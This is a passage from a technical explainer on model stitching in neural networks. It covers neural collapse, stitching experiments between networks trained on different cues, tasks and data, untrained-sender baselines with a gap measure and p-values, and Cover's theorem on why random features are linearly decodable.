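### Neural collapse

The worked example uses unusually convenient clusters, but training pushes the last layers of real classifiers towards this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They call what happens in this phase neural collapse, and it has four parts:

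1. The activations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible. For C classes the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1).
3. The weight vectors of the final linear classifier line up with the class means.
4. The network's decision reduces to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

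For three classes, the second property describes an equilateral triangle, such as the one formed by the points e₁, e₂ and e₃. Papyan and colleagues define the standard version of this arrangement for C classes by centring and rescaling the points e₁ to e_C. Class means arranged this way are always affinely independent. The fourth property describes the receiver in the example, which chooses the nearest target. If both networks have collapsed completely, a connector between their last layers only needs to rotate and rescale the sender's means, whichever labels it gives the clusters. This does not depend on what the classes are, so it would also apply to a sender trained on another task with the same number of classes.

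Collapse also explains why a successful stitch reveals so little about what the sender responds to. The sender maps all images of a class to a single point, and the connector handles that point the same way regardless of which differences between the images the sender learned to ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the misleading successes that Smith and colleagues found to this kind of failure to detect what each network ignores.

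A milder form of collapse begins well before the last layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured it in three architectures, using training images from five datasets. The spread within classes fell mostly in the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through the whole network. On simple datasets such as MNIST, choosing the nearest class mean reproduced the network's final answer at fairly shallow layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this happened only in the last layers, and training didn't noticeably reduce the spread within classes. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derived a formula for how relative spread decreases from layer to layer, but only for networks without nonlinearities.

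Many trained networks stay far from full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variation of about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. Ordinary training may also stop too early for collapse to occur. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked this kind of ratio in an image model and a language model, each on two datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. The worked example therefore most closely resembles small networks on easy tasks, which many stitching experiments use. Stitching can still work without full collapse, as long as the clusters are tight enough for the receiver to keep them apart.

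Stitching experiments measure accuracy on test images, so the spread of those images matters more than that of the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapses on its training images but not on its test images. Some test images then lie closer to the mean of a wrong class than to the mean of their own. A connector that only rotates and rescales leaves them closer to the wrong mean, so the hybrid makes the sender's mistakes, however accurate the receiver is on its own.

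## Stitching networks trained on different cues, tasks and data

Random clusters are an artificial sender, but researchers use stitching to compare trained networks. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Smith and Marcu (2024) used a series of experiments to argue that two networks can make the same predictions but represent very different information. Smith and colleagues went on to stitch together trained networks that they had good reason to think were different.

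The experiments follow two designs. In a common-task experiment, the connector is trained on a task that both networks can already solve, though they rely on different cues. This is close to how Bansal and colleagues use stitching. In a new-task experiment, the connector is trained on a task that the receiver never learned. This is further from normal practice, but it lets the experimenter remove the receiver's cue from the images completely.

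### Colour networks and digit networks on a common task

Smith and colleagues started from MNIST digits, turned the strokes white and gave each digit its own background colour. Every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. In these matched images, either the digit or the colour is enough to give the label. A network trained on them might use either cue, so Smith and colleagues used other training images to control which cue each network learned:

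- The digit network learned to name digits on randomly chosen backgrounds, where colour is no help.
- The colour network learned to name the background colour behind randomly chosen digits.
- The patch network learned to name plain patches of colour and never saw a digit.
- The matched network learned from the matched images themselves.

They also varied the background colour slightly from image to image, so that no network could rely on exact pixel values.

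All four were ResNet-18 networks. Smith and colleagues stitched them into the digit network at five cuts, using matched images to train and test the connector. At every cut, every hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone. The table gives accuracies on matched images for the cut before the first residual block, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Intact | Stitched into the digit network | With the digit network stitched into it |
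|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Patch | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Matched | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |

The colour network learned to ignore digits and the digit network learned to ignore colours, yet stitching one into the other gives a penalty of −2.1 percentage points. Under the usual interpretation of stitching, this means the two networks represent the same things. The patch network doesn't quite fit the design, because it scores only 68.6% on the matched images, whereas Smith and colleagues write that each of their networks scores over 98%. The lower score is presumably because its training images contained no white strokes.

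Other architectures gave less uniform results. Most VGG19 hybrids roughly equalled or beat the intact receiver. In a small LeNet-style network, Smith and colleagues stitched a sender trained on colour patches into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. Accuracy was about 77% at the first two cuts and about 98% and 97% at the next two, compared with a reference figure of 88.2%. They argue that the failures don't matter, because if networks with different cues can sometimes be stitched, a successful stitch can't show that two networks share a cue.

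### When each network appears better than the other

The digit network also improves when stitched to itself, from 97.8% to 99.5%. So 1.7 of the 2.1 points that the colour network seemed to add don't require a second network.

Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the connector does more than align two representations. Bansal and colleagues had argued that the connector adds no real capacity, but its training data may matter more than its capacity. In the self-stitched network, only the connector has been trained on images in which colour predicts the digit, so it can learn to use a cue that the rest of the network learned to ignore. An experiment with a single VGG19 digit network supports this explanation. The hybrid was about as accurate as the intact network when Smith and colleagues trained the self-stitching connector on randomly coloured digits, and more accurate when they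 trained it on matched images.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that a negative penalty means the sender's representation is better. Stitching the patch network into the digit network raises accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and stitching the digit network into the patch network raises it from 68.6% to 98.5%, which would make each network's representation better than the other's. Smith and colleagues call this a contradiction, and it is one if "better" describes the representations themselves. If "better" means only better for a particular set of late layers, the results are consistent, but then the penalty can't rank the two networks.

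They say the same thing happens at some layers with the colour and matched networks, but it doesn't happen at the cut shown in the table. There, the colour network already scores 100.0% and cannot improve, while the matched network falls from 99.9% to 98.1%. The clearest example therefore depends on the patch network's low starting accuracy.

### Penalising the connector's weights

If the connector is doing too much of the computation, restricting it further might expose the difference between the networks. Smith and colleagues tried this with a sender trained to classify the background colour and a receiver trained to classify the digit. They added an L1 penalty, λ‖θ‖₁, to the connector's loss, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the connector's weights. The penalty pushes these weights towards zero, more strongly when λ is larger.

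With λ = 0.01, the hybrid scored between 99.90% and 100% at all six cuts, even though the penalty term was already larger than the task loss. With λ = 0.1, accuracy ranged from 60% to 99.9%, and with λ = 1, accuracy collapsed at most of the cuts.

The larger penalties also damaged the stitch from the colour-naming network to itself, so they can't be used to tell similar networks from different ones. With λ = 0.1, this self-stitch was less accurate than the stitch between different networks at four of the six cuts. Just before the final classifier, the self-stitch scored 88.97%, while the stitch between different networks scored 99.92%.

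### Information that the sender carries but does not use

A defender of stitching can accept these numbers and still argue that the networks share information. The colour network ignores digits when it gives its answer, but its early layers may still carry the strokes. The connector could pass the strokes to the digit network's late layers, which would then recognise the digit as usual. Colour could also pass through the digit network's early layers. If so, the stitch's success would correctly indicate that both representations contain the digit's shape, but it would not show that both networks rely on it.

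Other experiments show connectors picking up cues that neither network learned to use. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, trained networks on ordinary images, then added a marker, a 4 × 4 square whose colour or position indicated the class, to each image used to train the connector. Connectors trained on the true labels or on the receiver's outputs exploited the markers, and their hybrids did worse on clean images than hybrids whose connectors were trained to match the receiver's activations. Connectors trained to match activations also exploited markers in fixed positions when the sender's deeper layers came from a network trained on ImageNet and the receiver had learned CIFAR-10.

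Smith and colleagues could have checked for leakage by testing their hybrids on images where the cues conflict, such as a 7 on the background colour of a 3. A hybrid would answer 7 if it was using the strokes and 3 if it was using the colour. For the hybrids in the table, they report accuracy only on matched images, where both cues indicate the same digit. They acknowledge that leakage could explain these results, and they designed the new-task experiments to rule it out.

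### Colour patches in a network that reads digits

In the simplest new-task experiment, the sender is the patch network and the receiver is a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, which classifies digits with 99.0% accuracy when intact. Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connector on plain colour patches, so the input contained no digits for the sender to pass information about. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every cut, and so did a hybrid with an untrained sender.

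As with random clusters, the connector only had to move each group of patches to where the receiver's late layers would assign it the correct output out of ten.

Like stitching labelled noise, this departs from stitching as Bansal and colleagues defined it, and a digit network would not normally be used to identify colours. Smith and colleagues reply that changing the task rules out leakage and shows that a stitch can succeed regardless of which input patterns produced the sender's representation.

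A stronger reply is that the same results can be rearranged into a common-task experiment. A set of cards could have a greyscale digit on the left half and a colour patch on the right, paired so that every 0 is next to red, every 1 next to green, and so on. The receiver is the digit network, applied to the left half, and the sender is the patch network, applied to the right half. Both networks can label the cards accurately, using different cues. The intact receiver still scores 99.0%. The hybrid receives only the colour patch, so it is the same hybrid that Smith and colleagues tested, and it still scores 100%.

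The penalty is −1 percentage point by Bansal and colleagues' definition. The networks are being compared on the same task, and leakage can't explain the success because the sender never sees the half of the card that contains the digit. Each network sees only half of the input, which is unusual, but the same would be true of two bird classifiers if one used the sound and the other used the picture from the same video. Requiring both networks to process the whole input would exclude such cases, but it would add a new condition on when stitching is valid, and it wouldn't guarantee that the networks used the same part of the input.

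### Photographs, stylised photographs and birdsong

Smith and colleagues then moved to ResNet-50 networks and harder data. Geirhos and colleagues had shown in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. They also made Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so networks have to rely more on shape. Smith and colleagues stitched a standard ImageNet network and one trained on Stylized ImageNet into each other.

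To test a larger difference, they used a receiver trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms of birdsong, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The sender was an ImageNet network, and the connector learned to sort photographs from ten ImageNet classes into the receiver's ten outputs. Their text is imprecise about which network was the sender, but their results table makes it clear.

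In each case, the connector was trained and tested on the sender's task. This leaves two possible baselines. The sender-task baseline is the intact receiver's accuracy on the same task as the hybrid, as in Bansal and colleagues' definition. The receiver-task baseline is the intact receiver's accuracy on the task it was trained for. The choice changes the verdict in all three cases:

| Sender → receiver | Hybrid, first to last cut | Sender-task baseline | Cuts that succeed | Receiver-task baseline | Cuts that succeed |
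|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39% to 74.34% | 60.18% | 4 of 6 | 56.18% | 6 of 6 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61% to 49.17% | 7.15% | 6 of 6 | 76.13% | 0 of 6 |
| Ten ImageNet classes → birdsong | 15.40% to 88.40% | 6.59% | 6 of 6 | 77.98% | 1 of 6 |

The sender-task baseline is too easy to pass when the receiver has never learned the task. The birdsong network scores 6.59% on photographs, below the 10% expected from guessing, so even a very poor hybrid would pass. Smith and colleagues therefore use whichever baseline is higher. This is usually the receiver-task baseline, but the network trained on stylised images does better on ordinary photographs than on its own task. By this rule, stitching succeeds at the last four cuts from ImageNet to Stylized, at none from Stylized to ImageNet, and only at the last cut from ImageNet to birdsong.

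The higher baseline is a stricter test, but it compares scores on two different tasks, one of which may be harder. At the last cut, the hybrids come fairly close to the sender's own accuracy. The ImageNet network scores 76.13% on photographs and its hybrid 74.34%, while the stylised network scores 56.18% on stylised images and its hybrid 49.17%. A hybrid can therefore beat the receiver-task baseline because the sender's task is easy, or miss it because that task is hard, whatever the two networks have in common. Smith and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to stitch from Stylized to ImageNet mainly to the stylised network's poor performance on its own data, and suggest that a better one might stitch successfully.

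The successful stitch from ImageNet to Stylized is weaker evidence than the experiment with colour patches. Both networks classify images into the same 1,000 classes, and the receiver classifies 60.18% of ordinary photographs correctly without stitching. An ImageNet network that relies mainly on texture may also represent much about shape. The hybrid could be using information that both networks share, so the result doesn't show that it was wrong to infer similarity from stitching.

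The birdsong result has a different weakness. At the last cut, only the receiver's final linear classifier remains. An affine connector followed by a linear classifier is also a linear classifier, and if the birdsong classifier's ten weight vectors are linearly independent, the right connector can make the combination match any linear classifier of the sender's activations. The 88.40% accuracy therefore mostly measures how well a linear classifier can separate ten kinds of photograph using an ImageNet network's features, and is almost no evidence of how the birdsong network represents sound.

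Smith and colleagues also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The birdsong stitch succeeds one cut earlier by this measure, with 98.60% against 96.07%. However, there are only ten classes, so random guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of 50%.

### An ImageNet sender on the receiver's own task

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues had already stitched an Inception network trained on ImageNet into one trained on CelebA's face attributes, but they tested the hybrid on the receiver's task. The hybrid had 99.77% of the receiver's accuracy at the earliest cut they report, and this share fell steadily to 97.02% at the last.

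These figures look better than they are, as did those for stitches between two CelebA networks, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute is right 80.5% of the time, or 87.63% of the receiver's accuracy. A more informative measure is the share of the receiver's advantage over this strategy that the hybrid keeps. This share is (99.77 − 87.63) / (100 − 87.63), or about 98%, at the earliest cut and about 76% at the last. Connectors fitted by direct matching did worse, keeping only about 47% at their lowest point.

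The CelebA hybrids become less accurate at later cuts, while the ImageNet and birdsong hybrids become more accurate. A later cut keeps more of the sender and less of the receiver. This lowers accuracy on face recognition, which only the receiver learned, and raises it when the sender was trained on the task.

Successful stitching across tasks is not always a false positive. In the early CelebA results, the ImageNet and CelebA networks may really have similar early layers, because edges and textures are useful for recognising both faces and objects. Csiszárik and colleagues mention that Lenc and Vedaldi had successfully stitched early layers of networks trained on different tasks, which suggested that those layers are fairly generic.

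### Autoencoders trained on different images

Smith and colleagues also tried networks that generate images. They used autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a code of 128 numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from that code. They trained autoencoders on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing and accessories) and CIFAR-10, then stitched the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 encoders into the MNIST decoder.

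No handwritten digit is the correct output for a picture of a coat, so they had to invent a target for the connector. In class mapping, they paired each category with a digit, for example bags with 0 and coats with 1, and matched images at random within each pair. The connector learned to make the decoder's output resemble the matched digit. In embedding mapping, they ignored the labels and compared codes. For each batch, they matched the connector's outputs one-to-one with codes from the MNIST encoder to minimize the total squared distance, and trained the connector to reduce that distance.

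Both methods produced images that looked like MNIST digits. Class mapping gave blurrier digits, probably because a coat matched with many different 1s during training produces their average. Embedding mapping gave clearer digits, but it only requires the connector's outputs to fall near the codes of real digits and doesn't fix in advance which garment should produce which digit.

The decoder can draw a digit from the encoding of a coat image or a photograph, so a plausible output doesn't mean the encoder represented anything about digits. Smith and colleagues judged the images by eye and had no baseline accuracy to compare them with. The experiment therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't test any of the usual criteria for a successful stitch.

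### Easy tasks and shared models of the world

The clearest results come from separating ten colours or ten digits, which is very easy, and misleading stitches might be rarer on harder problems. Smith and colleagues reply that networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple rules on harder data too. They add that nobody has a procedure for deciding when stitching can be trusted, so its users can't dismiss the easy cases.

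For harder tasks, such as ImageNet and its stylised version, it is less certain that the networks differ. Smith and colleagues accept this and base their claims on the controlled experiments, using results from the harder tasks only as supporting evidence.

The problem also occurs beyond coloured digits. Athanasiadis and colleagues later tested convolutional networks and transformers that relied on different information, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With direct matching, agreement between the hybrid's output probabilities and the receiver's often dropped at some cuts, but it was high again in the deeper layers of the convolutional networks and at the last layer of the transformers.

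Another possible explanation for the successful stitches is that the networks have more in common than they appear to. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn different tasks or from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If a birdsong network and an ImageNet network had both learned that shared model, it would be no surprise that they could be stitched together.

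Smith and colleagues reject this explanation for their results. They find it hard to see what shared understanding of reality networks could learn from ImageNet photographs, birdsong and clusters of random noise. The noise is the most convincing example. They think it more plausible that the stitches worked largely because the sender's activations were well clustered, regardless of what information formed the clusters.

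This doesn't refute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it does make a successful stitch poor evidence of convergence. Networks that had converged on the same model of the world might well be easy to stitch together, but networks that haven't converged are easy to stitch too. Smith and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on comparing the structure of representations and use functional alignment only as supporting evidence.

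## Untrained networks as a baseline for stitching

An untrained network has the same layers as a trained one, but its weights still have their random starting values. Stitching it into a trained receiver gives a null baseline, the score stitching reaches when the sender has learned nothing. If a trained sender does no better than this, its score can't be evidence of anything it learned. The baseline also tests the assumption that the connector is too weak to produce a good score by itself.

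Untrained layers transform the image at random, but they still pass on information because different images usually produce different activations. An untrained sender may therefore stitch well because the connector and receiver can compensate for almost any sender, or because the random layers leave the classes easy to separate. The baseline doesn't distinguish these explanations, but in either case the hybrid works without a trained sender.

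### Untrained senders on photographs

Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained ResNet-18 into one trained on CIFAR-10, and did the same on ImageNet. The penalty was low at the first few layers and high at deeper ones. They took the high penalties as confirmation that the connector was not learning the task. They said the early penalties were low because the early layers of a trained network behave much like those of a random network. CKA followed the same trend.

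At the first layer, the connector can account for much of the low stitching penalty. Suppose the first convolution has 64 filters, each of which computes a weighted sum of the 27 values in a 3 × 3 patch of a colour image. With random weights, these 64 sums almost certainly determine all 27 values. A 1 × 1 connector could therefore recombine the random filters into any other 3 × 3 filters, including the receiver's own. The nonlinearity after the convolution makes the recovery inexact, but a low penalty is still unsurprising.

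Bansal and colleagues also tried senders trained on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels replaced at random. The first half of the sender's layers worked about as well as the receiver's own when 10% or 50% of the labels were random, but not when all of them were. Training alone was therefore not enough to make those layers interchangeable with the receiver's.

Hernandez and colleagues used untrained networks more systematically. They built 16 small residual networks with 10 to 18 layers, trained each on CIFAR-10 to over 90% accuracy, and kept an untrained copy of each that scored about 10%, no better than guessing. They stitched every residual block of a sender into every residual block of a receiver. With an untrained sender, accuracy was low except in some combinations where both networks were cut at early layers. They suggest that the connector can easily undo a few random layers and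 give the receiver usable input.

With an untrained receiver, the exceptions were at the deepest cuts. After the last residual block, only average pooling and a random linear classifier remain, so the hybrid is effectively a linear classifier of the sender's activations, as it was at the birdsong network's last cut. High accuracy there shows that a linear classifier can predict the classes from the trained sender's activations, but it provides almost no information about the receiver.

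### Comparison with full fine-tuning

Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network to argue against measuring similarity by full fine-tuning, which freezes the sender's early layers and trains every layer above them. They froze the first layers of an untrained ResNet-164, a much deeper residual network, then reinitialised and trained the rest. They found that fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one, and concluded that it can overestimate similarity. This is expected at an early cut, because fine-tuning then trains nearly the whole network, which can learn the task from any input that preserves most of the image.

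By the same standard, stitching is unreliable wherever an untrained sender gives a low penalty. Bansal and colleagues don't apply this standard to their own early cuts, where they treat the low penalty as a property of early layers. The agreement with CKA gives them some support, since CKA uses no trained connector, but they argue elsewhere that CKA is a less suitable measure of similarity than stitching.

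### Untrained senders that succeed

Smith and colleagues repeated the check with digits and colours. They used only one or two untrained senders in some of these experiments, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Receiver and its training images | Images for the connector | Result with an untrained sender |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, digits on random colours | Digits on matching colours | Better than the intact receiver, worse than senders trained on colour |
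| ResNet-18, greyscale digits | Colour patches | 100% at every cut |
| ResNet-18, colour patches | Greyscale digits | Worse than a sender trained on digits, better than the receiver stitched to itself |
| VGG19, digits on random colours | Digits on random colours | Falls as the cut gets deeper |
| VGG19, digits on random colours | Digits on matching colours | Better than the receiver stitched to itself |

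In a small LeNet-style network, whether an untrained sender stitched successfully depended on the random seed. In the first run, a trained sender succeeded and an untrained one failed. When Smith and colleagues tried other seeds, some untrained senders succeeded too.

These results are compatible with those on photographs, given the difference in task difficulty. The two VGG19 experiments used the same receiver but different images for the connector. On random backgrounds, the hybrid has to recognise the shape of the digit, and each further random layer makes that harder. On matching backgrounds, it can use colour, and a large area of flat colour remains easy to identify after many random layers. Smith and colleagues used linear probes to confirm that colour patches stay separable in untrained networks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no cue this easy, so untrained senders fail after fewer layers.

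The position of the cut matters because most of these experiments cut both networks at the same depth, so a deeper cut replaces more trained layers with random ones. The receiver keeps nearly all its trained layers at the first cut but only its final classifier at the last. Hernandez and colleagues varied the two depths separately, and an untrained sender did well only when both were shallow. On CIFAR-10, the receiver's later layers evidently couldn't classify an image well when it had passed through only a few random layers.

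Untrained senders can also beat trained ones, so the null baseline is not a lower bound on how well trained senders perform. On greyscale digits, an untrained sender worked better than one trained on colour patches, and on matching backgrounds an untrained VGG19 worked better than one trained on digits. This is probably because training weakens cues that the network doesn't need, whereas random layers don't favour one cue over another.

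### What follows when an untrained sender succeeds

Smith and colleagues argue that these successes strengthen their case, because colour patches passed through random layers also form clusters that a connector can map to the receiver's classes. They describe the connector and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe". They also point out that Bansal and colleagues ran the untrained check on only one of their many architectures and did not require it before comparing models.

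If an untrained sender scores 100% on colour patches, one can also draw the narrower conclusion that colour patches are a bad task for comparing networks by stitching. This conclusion doesn't extend to deep cuts on CIFAR-10, where untrained senders do badly. Hernandez and colleagues used their controls in a similar way, to make sure that the connectors were not too powerful. Their stated requirement was that random networks should never give high similarity. Applied strictly, it would also exclude the shallow and deep cuts where their own random networks gave high similarity.

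The narrower conclusion holds for the colour patches, but it doesn't make stitching reliable on harder tasks. On ImageNet photographs, untrained senders have a high penalty at deep cuts. The random noise clusters stitched perfectly there, although their connector was trained on noise instead of photographs. A receiver that doesn't work with an untrained sender may therefore work with another sender that has nothing in common with the receiver.

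### Measuring the gap

The most useful way to report the baseline is as a difference:

gap = accuracy with the trained sender − accuracy with the untrained sender

The gap between the trained-sender and untrained-sender hybrids equals the untrained sender's stitching penalty minus the trained sender's, because the intact receiver's error cancels out. There is therefore no need to choose between the sender-task and receiver-task baselines. Using the gap also removes any accuracy that both hybrids get from always giving the most common answer, which was a large share of the CelebA scores.

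For the comparison to be fair, the two senders must differ only in their training, with the same architecture, cut and type of connector. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained linear maps to feed the output of image networks into GPT-J, a frozen language model, which then wrote captions for the images. The maps passed between 2 and 196 vectors per image, depending on the image network, and they acknowledge that they didn't control for this. An untrained copy of an image network passes on as many vectors as the trained original, so comparing those two removes the problem. They included untrained copies of two of their three image networks and trained every map for 15,000 steps.

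Both connectors also need the same amount of training and equal effort in choosing settings such as the learning rate. If an experimenter tunes these settings only for the trained sender, the untrained sender may score too low, making the gap too large. Hernandez and colleagues trained their connectors for four epochs, while Smith and colleagues trained most of those between their small networks for ten, so one paper's baseline can't be used for another's results.

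Several seeds are necessary for both the sender and the connector. The LeNet-style results suggest that one failed stitch from an untrained sender could be an accident, caused by the connector getting stuck at a poor solution, as Csiszárik and colleagues observed.

Suppose a receiver classifies 94% of photographs correctly, and a researcher tests one trained and five untrained senders at two cuts:

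| Cut | Trained sender | Untrained senders | Untrained average | Penalty of trained sender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 93% | 90%, 91%, 91%, 91%, 92% | 91% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Late | 92% | 32%, 35%, 38%, 41%, 44% | 38% | 2 points | 54 points |

At the early cut, an untrained sender gets within two points of the trained one, so the early result is hardly any evidence about what the sender learned. At the late cut, training the sender adds 54 points, even though the late stitch has a slightly larger penalty.

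*A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025), which compares AI models with brain networks, reports a similar difference between an observed score and the average of 1,000 randomised versions. It adds a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null model were true:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

Here N is the number of null scores and k is the number that are at least as high as the observed score. In the worked example, no untrained sender matches the trained one at either cut, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. A p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 untrained senders. A gap of 54 points is convincing with fewer, but establishing that a gap of two points is real would take that many untrained senders and several trained ones.

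Even when a trained sender reliably scores only slightly higher than untrained ones, it may have learned a lot. If untrained senders already score 91% and the receiver scores 94%, a trained sender has little room to do better.

The gap also doesn't show whether a hybrid beats the receiver only because the connector adds capacity. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which stitches large pretrained vision models, tests this with self-stitching, inserting the same connector into the sender and the receiver separately, at the same positions as in the hybrid.

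### Different cues with a large gap

Suppose that either texture or shape is enough to classify the photographs in the worked example, and that the sender relies on texture and the receiver on shape. At the late cut, the trained sender could still score 92% because it had learned to separate the classes by texture, and the untrained senders could still average 38% because they separated them poorly by either cue. The gap would show that training gave the sender something the receiver's late layers could use, but not that the two networks use the same cue.

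For digits on matching backgrounds, Smith and colleagues found that the colour network was a better sender than an untrained network, so the gap was positive even though the receiver relied on digits. The gap was small because the untrained senders already scored above the intact digit network's average of 97.8%, leaving room for only about two points of improvement.

Testing whether stitching is sensitive to the cue requires comparing trained senders that use different cues. Smith and colleagues made this comparison with the digit network as receiver and found that the colour network was a slightly better sender at the first cut than the digit network itself.

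## Why random features can be decoded linearly

An untrained sender can work only if its random layers leave the classes easy to tell apart. On simple images, even a linear classifier can separate them using the activations. People often conflate two common explanations for this. One is that the activations have so many dimensions that a linear classifier can separate almost any groups of points. The other is that random layers preserve differences already present in the images. High dimensionality can explain how a classifier fits its training labels, but only the preserved differences explain why it also classifies new images correctly.

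### Counting what a linear classifier can separate

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear classifier can reproduce. Take N points in n dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which can be done in 2^N ways. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that any n of them are linearly independent. By Cover's function-counting theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is exactly

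C(N, n) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1) ]

An offset counts as one more feature that always equals 1, so a classifier with an offset on 512 features has n = 513.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the N old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because tilting it slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, n−1) of the old labellings allow both labels. Therefore C(N+1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n−1).

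For the four corners of a square and a linear classifier with an offset, N = 4 and n = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The other two give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels. This is the XOR problem, as in the example of two coin flips whose label depends on whether they differ.

Dividing C(N, n) by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than n heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Separation is therefore certain up to N = n, has a probability of one half at N = 2n, and soon becomes very unlikely beyond that, so people give the capacity of a linear classifier as two points per dimension. With 512 features and an offset, the capacity is 1,026 images. The classifier can separate about 99% of the labellings of 950 images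 but only about 1% of the labellings of 1,100.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With 512 features, a linear classifier can separate fewer than one in 10^13,000 of the possible two-class labellings of those images. Having ten classes doesn't help, because a linear classifier that gets every image right must separate each pair of classes, and any two classes together contain 10,000 images.

Earlier layers have far more features. A map with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536, more than the 50,000 training images, so a linear classifier on the flattened map can fit any training labels if the activations are in general position. But fitting the training labels doesn't guarantee accuracy on test images. If the ten labels were assigned at random, the classifier could still fit all 50,000 training images but would get only about 10% of new images right.

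Even on the 50,000 training images, a 1×1 connector can fit only a tiny fraction of the possible ten-class labellings. Specifying an arbitrary labelling takes about 166,000 bits, but the connector's 4,096 weights and 64 offsets hold only 133,120 bits as 32-bit numbers. Everything else in the hybrid is frozen except for a few hundred numbers in batch normalisation, which don't make up the difference.

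The theorem also can't explain why untrained senders succeed on one task and fail on another. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) applies it to the features of any non-linear map. As long as the features are in general position, the count depends only on the number of points and features, so it is the same for a trained network and an untrained one. Real activations may not be in general position, in which case the count is lower. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) gives the example of points on a union of two linear subspaces.

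### What a random layer preserves and what it adds

A random linear layer roughly preserves the distances between images. If the layer has k outputs and its weights are independent Gaussian values, suitably scaled, the squared distance between two images stays the same on average, with a typical relative error of √(2/k). For k = 512, this error is about 6%, or 3% for the distance itself. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that one projection can roughly preserve the distances between all pairs of points at once, and that the number of dimensions it needs for a given error grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Classes that lie well apart in the input therefore stay apart in the layer's output.

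A linear layer can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't already. If R is the random matrix, x the original image and w the classifier's weights, then w·(Rx) = (Rᵀw)·x, so every linear classifier on the projection is also a linear classifier on the original image.

A random non-linear layer can, and XOR is the smallest example. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the label depend on whether they match. Their product ab is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, but no linear function of a and b separates the two cases. Now add one unit with weights 2 and 1, followed by a ReLU, the common non-linearity that replaces negative numbers with zero:

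| a | b | Unit h = max(0, 2a + b) | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

In all four rows, ab = 2h − 2a − b − 2. A linear classifier that receives a, b and h can therefore solve XOR exactly. Any two nonzero weights would work in place of 2 and 1.

Random units can also make the labels linearly decodable without a and b. They fail only if they all respond to the same two neighbouring corners and output zero for the other two, because those two have different labels and a decoder can't tell them apart. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, ten random units fail this way about four times in a million.

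The same effect helps with colour patches. A flat patch is described by three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a purely linear network could spread ten colours over at most three dimensions. Ten affinely independent class means need nine dimensions, and random non-linear layers can add the other six.

For larger problems, the usual theory comes from Rahimi and Recht (2007), who showed how to draw random features whose dot products approximate a chosen kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The error shrinks as the number of features grows. A linear classifier on such features can approximate any classifier that adds up weighted similarities to the training images.

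Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, restate the consequence that, given enough random features, a linear map can recover to any desired accuracy any quantity in the family of functions that the kernel defines. They tested this with inputs generated from two hidden coordinates, which a linear map recovered almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units. The number of features needed depends on the quantity, and two coordinates are an easy case.

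### Why the classes become harder to read with depth

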